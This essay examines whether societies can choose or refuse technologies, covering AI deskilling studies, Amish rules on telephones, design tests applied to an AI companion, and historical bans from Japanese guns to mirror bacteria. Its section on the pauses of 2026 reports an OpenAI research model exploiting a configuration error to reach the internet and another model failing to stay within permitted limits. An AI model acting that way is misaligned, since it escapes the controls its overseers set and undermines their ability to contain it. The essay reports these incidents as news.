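Pilots who rely on automation can lose track of what their aircraft is doing, and researchers have looked for a similar effect in doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the result.

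The study had only 19 doctors and no comparison clinics that never got the AI. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the doctors found just as many advanced adenomas as before. The doctors also had 28 years of practice on average, so it would be surprising if they had lost their skills in three months. Perhaps they paid less attention when the AI they usually used was off. A patient could still die as a result, but inattention would be much easier to correct than lost skill.

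Patients may still benefit overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials, with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they did not. But her own hospital tried a similar tool, found no improvement and stopped using it. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, some of the trials may also have exaggerated the benefit by comparing doctors using AI with doctors whom AI had already made careless.

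Randomised studies of students provide more definite evidence. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils maths practice with or without GPT-4 (*PNAS*, 2025). Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but did 17 per cent worse than them in a later exam where no one had AI. A third group used a version that teachers had set up to give hints instead of answers. These pupils did far better in practice than those without AI and about as well in the exam.

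Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after about ten minutes. They gave fraction problems to Americans recruited online, let some of them use GPT-5, and then took it away without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, with 305 people in the final sample, those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone. The AI group also skipped about twice as many.

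The researchers in that experiment excluded people who couldn't solve basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying, so more people with weak maths skills stayed in that group. When the researchers fixed this and repeated the experiment with 585 people, the gap shrank, with scores of 71 and 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance. So the effect on solving problems looks real but modest, and there is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that AI reduces persistence.

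How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. In the second experiment, people who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had it. Participants chose how to use it, though, so those who wanted answers may have cared less to begin with. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem in its study of logic puzzles. Making help from a simulated AI cheaper led people to ask for more of it, and people who asked did worse once the help was removed, but some of them probably asked because they were struggling.

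AI assistance can also reduce how much professionals learn when they take on something new. In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one, and they did not finish the task significantly faster.

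AI can also teach well. Gregory Kestin and colleagues built a tutor for a Harvard physics course that takes students through a problem one step at a time, and tested it on 194 students (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). The students learned about twice as much with it as they did in a good class on similar material, and in less time. The harm to learning seems to come from tools that simply hand over the answers, rather than from AI in general. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what years of such help would do, or whether people would choose the tutor when they could just get the answer.

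### No untreated world

Evidence of this kind can settle whether a certain chatbot weakens pupils' algebra or whether phone pouches improve their test scores, but not whether technology as a whole makes lives worse, mainly because there is nothing to compare it with. Castelo's volunteers gave up the internet on their phones, but their friends, employers and doctors didn't. Tanzanians have vaccines and mobile phones, so Tanzania doesn't show what life would be like without modern technology. Comparing the present with the past doesn't isolate technology's effect either, because religion, government and family size were changing at the same time.

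Happiness surveys also leave out people who died young. Suppose, with invented scores, that 100 babies are born in a village in 1800. Forty-three die before age five, and the 57 survivors grow up to rate their lives at 7 out of 10. In a modern town, 96 out of 100 survive and rate their lives at 6.5. Average happiness has fallen by half a point, so the survey alone would suggest that life had got worse. But 39 of the people surveyed in the modern town would have died as young children in the village. Whether their lives are worth half a point of everyone else's happiness is a moral question, and most of their parents would easily say yes.

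People also change what they mean by a good life. A woman who rates her life 7 out of 10 is comparing it with lives she knows about, and she doesn't add a point for having lost no children to diphtheria. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik have tried to correct for this using old American surveys that asked people to rate both their present lives and their lives a few years earlier. By their estimate, Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, and Easterlin's flat line appeared because people kept raising their standards. Their method depends on people accurately remembering how they used to feel, which they often don't.

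Changing standards could hide a loss just as easily. Someone who has never spent a winter evening with her family in the only warm room of the house won't rate her life lower for lacking that experience. It might help to compare her with people who still live that way, such as the Amish, who have rejected many of the technologies their neighbours use. But they also differ from their neighbours in religion, and those who dislike the life can leave before anyone surveys them.

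## How would a community choose technologies by its values?

The Amish choose their technology together, by asking what it would do to their church and their families. They are Christians who travel by horse and buggy and live mostly in the rural United States. They accept some machines, though outsiders often suppose they reject them all. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, the historian Steven Nolt (2015) describes an Amish man who holds patents and runs a workshop full of modern machine tools but refuses to have a mobile phone.

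### How an Amish district decides

Each Amish church district, a congregation of about 20 to 40 households, makes its own decisions, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Members call their rules the *Ordnung*, German for "order", and seldom write them down. They review the rules together twice a year, before communion. Only men can be bishops or ministers, but every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't impose a decision, though he can delay one by keeping it off the agenda.

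Anyone who wants a change has to argue for it, but the rules leave room for experiments. A district might forbid telephones in the house without specifying how far away a shared one must be. Someone might then put a phone in his workshop. The neighbours watch what happens, and after some months or years they either get used to it or tell him to stop. These informal trials let people judge a tool by its effects on families they know.

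The Amish also distinguish between owning a technology and using it. A man may pay a non-Amish driver to take him somewhere but may not own a car, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but may not install them at home. Nolt explains that the Amish worry most about technology that makes people independent of one another. A man who has to ask for a lift still depends on somebody, so the distinction fits that concern, though it can look like hypocrisy.

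The Amish object to mains electricity for a similar reason. Once every room has a socket, a family has more or less decided to plug things in. They prefer to decide first whether they want a refrigerator, and then find a way to run it, such as propane. The rules are strictest in schools, a little looser in homes, and looser still on distant building sites.

### From the party line to the mobile phone

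Telephone companies began competing for farmers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, in the late 1890s. Some farmers built their own lines and used their barbed-wire fences to carry calls. Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, explains that the Amish saw the practical benefits but feared that the telephone would replace visits and draw people's attention away from home. Some Amish families installed telephones anyway. After gossip on the lines led to quarrels, the Lancaster Amish disconnected their home telephones in 1910. Umble reports that some members lost their place in the church over the dispute.

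They continued to make calls from shared phone booths, which neighbouring families put up at the ends of farm lanes. Someone could ring a doctor there but would be less tempted to chat all evening. Business owners later moved telephones closer to their shops. Some still advertise a half-hour in the early morning when they will be beside an outdoor phone.

The sociologist Donald Kraybill, who has written books on the Amish with Nolt, calls this kind of bargaining "negotiating with modernity" (Anabaptist World, *Tech-savvy Amish*). Within about a generation, most Amish households have moved from farming to wages or small businesses, which Kraybill considers the most consequential change since the Amish came to North America (Stuhldreher, 2016, *21st-century pressures raise dilemmas, shift boundaries in Amish life*). The move away from farming also made telephones much harder to refuse. Amish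 builders took up mobile phones in the early 1990s because new housing sites had no landlines, and after the 2009 recession more business owners argued that they couldn't compete for customers without them. The Amish thus face a milder form of the competition that Dafoe describes between countries.

Many Amish districts might have accepted mobile phones if the phones had only made calls and not connected to the internet. In 2014 an Amish businessman who had given up his own phone told young people in Lancaster that individuals can't make consistently good choices alone. He said they need the church's help, which nobody can give when the phone keeps their choices private. Some districts compromised by allowing a box that carries calls over the mobile network to an ordinary cordless handset, without texts or internet. In exchange, members who had mobile phones gave them up.

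Amish communities can share a faith and a method of choosing technologies and still disagree about a particular device. Mobile phones have been common for years among the Amish around Shipshewana, Indiana, while members of a very strict group in upstate New York won't speak into any telephone and ask outsiders to call for them.

### What it costs to be Amish

Elizabethtown College estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults. Hardly anyone joins from outside. The college says the population doubles about every 20 years, though at last year's growth rate of 2.5 per cent, doubling would take 28 years.

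The evidence on Amish well-being is older and mixed. In *Beyond Money*, Ed Diener and Martin Seligman (2004) compared surveys that measured life satisfaction on a seven-point scale. Amish people in Pennsylvania averaged 5.8, the same as a group of the richest Americans. Amish people in Illinois averaged 4.9, about the same as college students around the world.

The retention rate may overstate how much members support the Amish way of life, because leaving is hard. According to Elizabethtown College, the Old Order Amish forbid high school and college, so most children finish school at about 14. The US Supreme Court allowed this in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), over a partial dissent from Justice William Douglas, who thought the Court should have found out what all the children involved wanted. Someone who leaves at 20 has no high-school diploma and may know few people outside the community.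 Those who join promise to keep the Ordnung for life, and the church can excommunicate and shun them if they break that promise.

The Amish also rely on things they couldn't provide for themselves. Their Ordnung forbids them to join the military, so other people defend the country. They go to hospitals but don't train doctors. In Lancaster County, the Clinic for Special Children uses genetic testing to treat inherited disorders that are unusually common among Amish and Mennonite children. This reliance doesn't make their choices wrong, but it means their example shows how a minority can limit technology, not how a whole country could.

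### Three written tests

People without an Ordnung need some other way to decide. In his 1987 essay "Why I Am Not Going to Buy a Computer", Wendell Berry set out nine standards for a new tool:

1. It should cost less than the tool it replaces.
2. It should be no larger in scale.
3. It should do clearly better work.
4. It should use less energy.
5. If possible, it should run on solar energy, which for Berry includes the energy of the user's body.
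6. An ordinary person with the right tools should be able to repair it.
7. People should be able to buy it and have it repaired near home.
8. It should come from a small, privately owned shop that will take it back for repairs.
9. It should leave alone whatever is already good, including family and community ties.

Berry mentioned in his essay that his wife typed his manuscripts on a 1956 typewriter. When Harper's reprinted it, some readers wrote to suggest that she was his labour-saving device. They had a point, because comparing a new tool with an old one can leave out the person who does the work.

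Illich's criteria in *Tools for Conviviality* are mainly about freedom. He calls a tool convivial to the extent that anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they have chosen. One person's use shouldn't prevent another's, nobody should need a certificate to use the tool, and nobody should have to use it just because it exists.

The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on risks to civilisation, proposes "axiological design", named after axiology, the philosophical study of value. The project wants designers to treat a product's effects on people's minds and habits as part of the design. One of its examples is the bathroom scale, which works as its makers intended but also gave people a number to worry about every morning. Many now care more about their weight than about better measures of health.

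They reject both the assumption that technology is good and "luddite design", their term for design that assumes it is bad. They argue that people who refuse new technologies lose power to those who adopt them. The Amish are only a partial counterexample because, although they have thrived for over a century after disconnecting their telephones, a much more powerful society has protected them.

Value sensitive design, developed in the 1990s, is a more established method with a milder aim. *About VSD* describes how designers identify everyone a product affects, including people who never use it, and consider their values throughout the design process. The stated aim is "progress (not perfection)". Designers have used the method to explore how mobile phones could help keep homeless young people safe. But by the time anyone applies it, someone has usually already decided to build the product.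 In 2011, Eric Baumer and Six Silberman urged designers to consider not building a technology at all.

### An AI companion for a fourteen-year-old

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72 per cent had tried one and about half used one regularly.

Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl has one on her phone. It remembers what she tells it, answers at any hour, and messages her if she stays away.

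Berry would begin by asking what it replaces. If it replaces her diary, it probably costs more, certainly uses more energy, and depends on a data centre that neither she nor any local shop could repair. It might do better work, because a diary can't answer her. If it replaces evenings with her friends, it fails the ninth standard, which matters most here. If she has no friends, it might pass the ninth but would still fail most of the others. So Berry would refuse it, but the standards about energy and repair would also rule out video calls with her grandmother.

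The companion does surprisingly well by Illich's criteria. She needs no training or certificate to use it, she doesn't stop anyone else from using it, nobody makes her use it, and she chooses what to talk about. But the messages that call her back make it harder to use the companion as seldom as she likes, and they serve the company's purpose. Without them, the companion would look rather like the telephone, which Illich admired. He would have more reason to object if most of her classmates came to confide in machines and she could no longer find anyone willing to listen, because the companion would then have a radical monopoly.

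The Consilience Project bases axiological design on five propositions about technology, and each suggests something for the designer to investigate.

1. **Values.** She might value friends less because they get bored and have problems of their own.
2. **Other technologies.** The companion gives her another reason to keep a smartphone beside her bed, and may lead to new devices that listen all day.
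3. **Habits.** She might turn to it whenever she feels lonely, before she has tried anyone else.
4. **Power.** A company would hold a record of her secrets.
5. **Mind and self-image.** If it always takes her side in a quarrel, she may get less practice at seeing the other person's.

These are guesses, and companions are too new for anyone to have followed a child who used one throughout adolescence. A designer who took these guesses seriously would have to test them before selling the product, and might build a companion that disagrees with the child, stops at bedtime and encourages her to call a friend.

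| Version of the companion | Berry | Illich | Axiological design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages her to bring her back | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Only replies when she writes | Refuse | Allow, while people are still easy to talk to | Test it first |
| Also stops at bedtime and sends her to her friends | Refuse | Doubtful, because it overrides her choices | Perhaps allow, if trials go well |

The last row shows the sharpest disagreement. Somebody else has chosen the features that might protect her mind, and Illich distrusted experts who manage people for their own good. But his criteria depend on the user knowing her own purposes. At fourteen she is still working them out, partly in conversation with the companion, so the axiological approach seems better suited to her. It would be easier to side with Illich if the user were a lonely man of fifty.

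A value sensitive designer would also consult her friends and parents, and would probably arrive at something like the third version. An Amish district would probably refuse all three versions, because nobody else could hear the conversations.

### Refusing together in the city

Some people who don't share a church, as the Amish do, have tried to refuse technology together. The Summer of Ludd, a free festival in New York, ran from 28 June to 5 July 2026 and offered clothes-mending, phone-free dancing and lessons in flirting offline. Its anonymous organisers spoke to reporters through a puppet made of rubbish. They advertised with posters, a telephone line and printed guides. TGCOM24's *Il luddismo è tornato così cool da meritarsi un suo festival* puts the number of guides at more than 15,000.

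There is no reliable total for attendance, but the individual events were small by New York standards. LiFO's *Στη Νέα Υόρκη, η Gen Z κλείνει το κινητό* reports a few hundred people at one of the first performances. 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again* reports about a hundred at a march in gnome hats. The Blue and White, a student magazine at Columbia University, gave roughly the same number for a similar march in September 2025. Luddite Clubs, mostly for students, exist in some 25 communities and campuses, according to the activist Logan Lane, as cited in the blog post *Luddite protest in New York* (2025).

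Most of these people don't see technology itself as the threat. In Brooklyn Eagle's *New Yorkers building a future without smartphones*, Peter Schmidt, who runs a school allied with the festival, says smartphones could be very helpful and blames the business of selling attention. When a woman at one event felt guilty for taking out her phone to save a new friend's number, an organiser told her that this was what technology was for. A Free Press reporter at the festival's conference found that nobody seemed sure what to do next.

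The festival also had nothing like an Ordnung to help people once they went home. Max Karpawich, a 24-year-old software engineer whom the Brooklyn Eagle interviewed, spent a year switching between a flip phone and a smartphone. He kept going back to the smartphone because he needed maps and his job required him to be on call. He finally settled on an iPhone with an app he had written to block the addictive parts.

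Parents' pledges come closer to the Amish method, because families who know one another agree on a rule. In 2023, parents' associations at all eight primary schools in the Greystones area of Ireland adopted a voluntary code against smartphones for primary-school children. In Britain, the campaign Smartphone Free Childhood asks parents not to give their child a smartphone before age 14. Its pact had more than 100,000 signatures by early 2025, roughly one for every hundred pupils in the country, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many parents will keep the pledge when their 13-year-old pleads for a phone.

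### Whose values?

Amish adults chose to join their church, agree about God, and can exclude anyone who breaks the rules. Most citizens of a modern state never chose to join it, they agree about much less, and a decent state can't exclude them for owning a phone.

The Consilience Project wants designers to work through moral disagreements instead of treating values as a matter of taste. It suggests that sanity, dignity and justice should set limits on technology. Nearly everyone accepts those words, but people apply them differently. A religious father might think that an AI companion offends his son's dignity, while the son, who is gay and has told only the companion, might think it is the only thing in the house that respects his dignity.

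A critic of technology can reply that leaving the choice to the market isn't neutral either. A council that takes housing applications only online favours people with computers, whether or not anyone voted for that. This seems right, but it shows only that the state has to make some choices, not that it should choose a whole way of life.

Illich's criteria are probably the easiest for a pluralist state to adopt, because they let people choose their own purposes. A monk and a gambler could both support a law that requires councils and banks to serve people without smartphones, or one that forbids apps to pester users who have stopped opening them. Berry's ninth standard requires people to agree on what is already good, so it suits families, schools, congregations and perhaps towns. Such groups can refuse many more technologies than a state can, provided their members are able to leave in practice,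 and a girl who finished school at 14 may find leaving very difficult.

Small groups can refuse only what they can keep out. Parents in Greystones can agree not to buy phones for ten-year-olds, but they can't protect their children from a weapon or pollutant made elsewhere.

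## Can a civilisation give up a technology?

A town that agrees not to make a new germ can still be infected by one made elsewhere. Giving up the most dangerous technologies would therefore require agreement from nearly everyone able to build them. In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for something close to that in his Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The essay quotes a passage about people drifting into dependence on machines. Joy had seen some merit in the passage before he learned that Theodore Kaczynski, who had badly injured a friend of Joy's with a bomb, had written it.

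### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). Nuclear weapons need rare materials and a government's money, but he thought these newer technologies might need little more than knowledge. Their products might also copy themselves, so a germ or microscopic machine that escaped from a laboratory could multiply until it had destroyed much of life on Earth. His remedy, as Dixon reports in *Manifest Technology*, was voluntary "relinquishment", which means choosing to give up a technology or not to develop it.

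Joy based his warning on the history of the atomic bomb. Many physicists joined the American project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mostly to momentum, since the first test was only about two months away.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book had introduced Joy to Kaczynski's passage, accepted that the dangers were real. In a letter in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, he wrote that they disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment. He thought nobody could give up a whole field. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he argued that nanotechnology is where miniaturisation leads and that countless separate projects are pursuing it. He said that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide", and that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise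 to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

Kurzweil preferred to ban specific things. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he endorsed a proposed rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. The rule would allow machines that need copying instructions from a central computer. He expected such rules only to give people time to develop defences.

He was right that "nanotechnology" is too broad to ban. His argument that a ban would drive work underground is weaker, because a secret laboratory can't advertise for staff, publish its results or easily order equipment, which slows its work. But nobody has yet built the machines that worried Joy, so neither man's proposal has been properly tested.

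### Why restraint might always fail

Nick Bostrom has proposed a general reason for pessimism, the technological completion conjecture. As EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states it, people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow if they keep trying to develop science and technology.

The conjecture is hard to test because "eventually" has no deadline, so even a ban that held for 500 years wouldn't refute it. It also concerns what people can do, so a society that knew how to clone a person but never did wouldn't refute it either.

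Competition is a better reason to expect failure. Dafoe's argument about rival states applies to companies too, since a firm that turns down a profitable product leaves the customers to its competitors. Numbers matter as well. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that when many people could each take an action alone, it becomes almost certain that somebody will. Suppose *n* governments or laboratories could break a ban, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in any year. Then

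chance that the ban survives *t* years = (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If five governments could break a ban, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, the ban has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. With two governments and a 0.1 per cent chance each, it has about a 90 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats governments' decisions as independent, which they aren't, because governments watch one another. But it suggests that some bans are very unlikely to last while others have a good chance, and history has examples of both.

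### Guns in Japan

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin claimed that by the end of the century Japan had more guns than any country in Europe, and then went back to the sword. From 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who had just unified the country, required gunmakers to have licences and gradually ordered fewer guns. Perrin thought that the samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman.

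Historians of Japan have criticised this account. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and both sides fired them in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. David Howell and others have shown that farmers also kept many guns, mostly to drive wild boar and deer off their crops. So Japan kept its guns but largely stopped fighting with them and improving them for a little over two centuries.

That restraint did Japan almost no harm while it lasted, because the country was at peace and the shoguns had closed it to most foreigners. A single government could license the gunmakers and survey the guns in the villages. The harm became clear in 1853, when American warships arrived with far better artillery. The peace was probably more a cause of the neglect of guns than a result of it, so Perrin's story gives little hope that a country with armed rivals could do the same.

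### Biological weapons

Joy's favourite example was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Richard Nixon announced in 1969. The United States gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons, its advisers thought germs were unreliable on a battlefield, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly have helped poorer countries. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, came into force in 1975 and now has more than 180 members.

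The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped launch it and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

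*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as the best example of a government secretly defying a norm. The secrecy suggests that the norm had some force. But it didn't protect people who lived near the plant, because the government hid its anthrax instead of giving it up.

### Cloned people and mirror bacteria

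In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of human babies, though the United States has no federal law against it and the United Nations' 2005 declaration on human cloning isn't binding. Nearly thirty years after the announcement, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human baby. A company called Clonaid claimed one in 2002 but never produced any evidence.

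People have lost very little by refusing to clone humans, since most infertile couples have better options and cloning kills many embryos. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the apparent absence of human clones is due to restraint rather than lack of interest. Nobody checks systematically for cloned babies, who would look like any others, but a scientist who wanted credit would have to tell somebody. He Jiankui, a Chinese biologist, broke a related taboo by editing the genes of twin girls, whose birth he announced in 2018. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

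The newest case is "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right glove, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Thirty-eight scientists warned in the journal Science in December 2024 that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally attack bacteria couldn't infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and crops. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and asked researchers not to make one. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

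This is the kind of fine-grained relinquishment Kurzweil wanted. The scientists would still allow mirror-image molecules, which might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. So far the restraint has lasted less than two years and required almost no sacrifice, and it depends mainly on funders and the few laboratories with the skills. Researchers have since argued about where to stop, such as whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Restraint will be harder to maintain if the permitted research makes a mirror organism cheap to build.

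### Temptations that people resisted

All these sacrifices were fairly small, so we can't tell from them whether people will give up something valuable. AI Impacts looked for cases where they did, and its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes three it has investigated.

**Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could reduce global warming. AI Impacts estimates the benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, and the cost at only $1–10 billion a year. Climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. But in 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on research, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

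Italians voted against nuclear power, and the United States kept it legal while imposing safety rules that, by AI Impacts' account, made plants ten times as expensive to build. The group estimates that such refusals lead to the loss of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Refusal also reinforced itself, because engineers who build few reactors don't learn to build them cheaply.

In a **challenge trial**, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts thinks this might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of people, but nobody ran such a trial until several vaccines had been approved. Regulators had a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

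These cases are a serious problem for anyone who says that no society can resist a profitable technology. However, AI Impacts admits a large doubt about them, because no single person or company could have kept most of the money. For example, a drug company wouldn't have earned trillions by ending the pandemic a month earlier. Critics of technology also have little reason to celebrate these cases, because people who refuse a technology that would save thousands of lives a year may simply be making a mistake.

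### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

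In August, Anthropic wrote in a post titled "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

These decisions show that a company can stop quickly when it is frightened, but they are weak evidence that anyone could stop for good. OpenAI lost no staff, no computers and probably little of its position in 11 days, whereas a company that stopped for ten years would lose nearly everything to its rivals. OpenAI also used the time to strengthen its defences so that training could restart, so it wasn't trying to give up the technology.

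In 1974, biologists put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The pause may have been wise, but it led to more genetic engineering. Biologists went ahead after agreeing on safety rules at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and a large industry grew out of the technique.

Voters have tried to stop data centres more permanently. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts 46 results that limited data centres and one that favoured them as of 13 November, with four more votes due in December. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote on bonds of up to $50 billion, but not on whether to build the centre. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, has extended its moratorium to June 2027.

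These votes are impressive because they went against some very rich companies, but they restrict much less than the totals suggest. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), is misleading because the measures were local. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. Many others apply only to centres above 25 megawatts or last only 180 days, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Demand remains strong, and a company that loses in Ohio can build elsewhere. The new limits may even let owners of existing centres charge higher rents.

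### What the successes have in common

| Case | Advantage lost | Can others see a violation? | Who could break the rule | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Little until 1853 | Yes, one government licensed the makers | Lords under a single ruler | Some, among samurai |
| Biological weapons | Little for nuclear powers | Rarely | Dozens of states | Strong in public |
| Human cloning | Little | Only if someone talks | Many well-equipped laboratories | Strong |
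| Mirror bacteria | Little so far | Perhaps, while few laboratories have the skills | A handful of laboratories | New, mostly among specialists |
| Advanced AI | Potentially enormous | Partly | A few companies and states | Weak |

The first column seems to matter most. Restraint has lasted longest where people gave up little, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a country will give up a technology that makes it rich or powerful. A taboo can help prevent open violations, but the Soviet programme shows that it may do little to prevent hidden ones.

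Chlorofluorocarbons are the most encouraging case, because they were already in millions of refrigerators and spray cans when scientists found that they damaged the ozone layer. Nearly every country phased them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and anyone with the right instruments can measure the gases in the air. When emissions of one of them rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted.

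Advanced AI currently needs large, conspicuous buildings, and few organisations can afford to develop it, which should make a limit easier to enforce. But AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a new AI can be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. A limit that only partly succeeds might not be enough, because a single AI system might be dangerous to the whole world. By contrast, a country that builds half as many nuclear reactors roughly halves its nuclear waste.

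### Bostrom's urn

In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom asks what would happen if people discovered something they could neither use safely nor forget. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

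In his main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. A government that learned of this first might ban nuclear physics, but the physicists it dismissed would try to guess the reason, and foreign physicists would discover the method independently. It might confiscate glass, but broken glass is everywhere. Sooner or later hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen. People were lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

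The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The condition has three parts:

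1. States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop a small group from doing something that nearly everybody abhors.
2. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
3. People have very varied motives. Many largely follow their own interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

One discovery could ruin such a world even without giving individuals bombs. It might give countries an advantage if they attack first, or give billions of people a reason to do something that is harmless until everyone does it, like a much worse version of burning coal. An experiment could also go wrong. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

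Bostrom calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising". Because he counts ideas and methods as technology, it would require people everywhere to stop inventing almost anything. He thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. A critic who admires Morris's England could dispute that, because people might live well for thousands of years without inventing much. Bostrom does favour giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. He also recommends differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

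He considers two remedies for a black ball that arrives anyway. The first is policing that stops crimes before they happen. In a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI systems monitor the recordings, and officers intervene if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The surveillance might have to be in place before the technology is discovered, because there could be only days or hours to act afterwards. The second remedy is a world authority strong enough to overrule any state, or a single superpower able to play that role.

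Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should build this surveillance or a world government. He warns that surveillance could protect a tyrant from rebellion, and that if fanatics took over a world government, there might be no other country left to show a better way.

### Who would enforce a refusal?

This is awkward for critics of technology, because many of them dislike central power and constant monitoring at least as much as they dislike machines. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, an early reply to Joy, calls voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and says that enforcing it would turn it into a "frightening dystopia".

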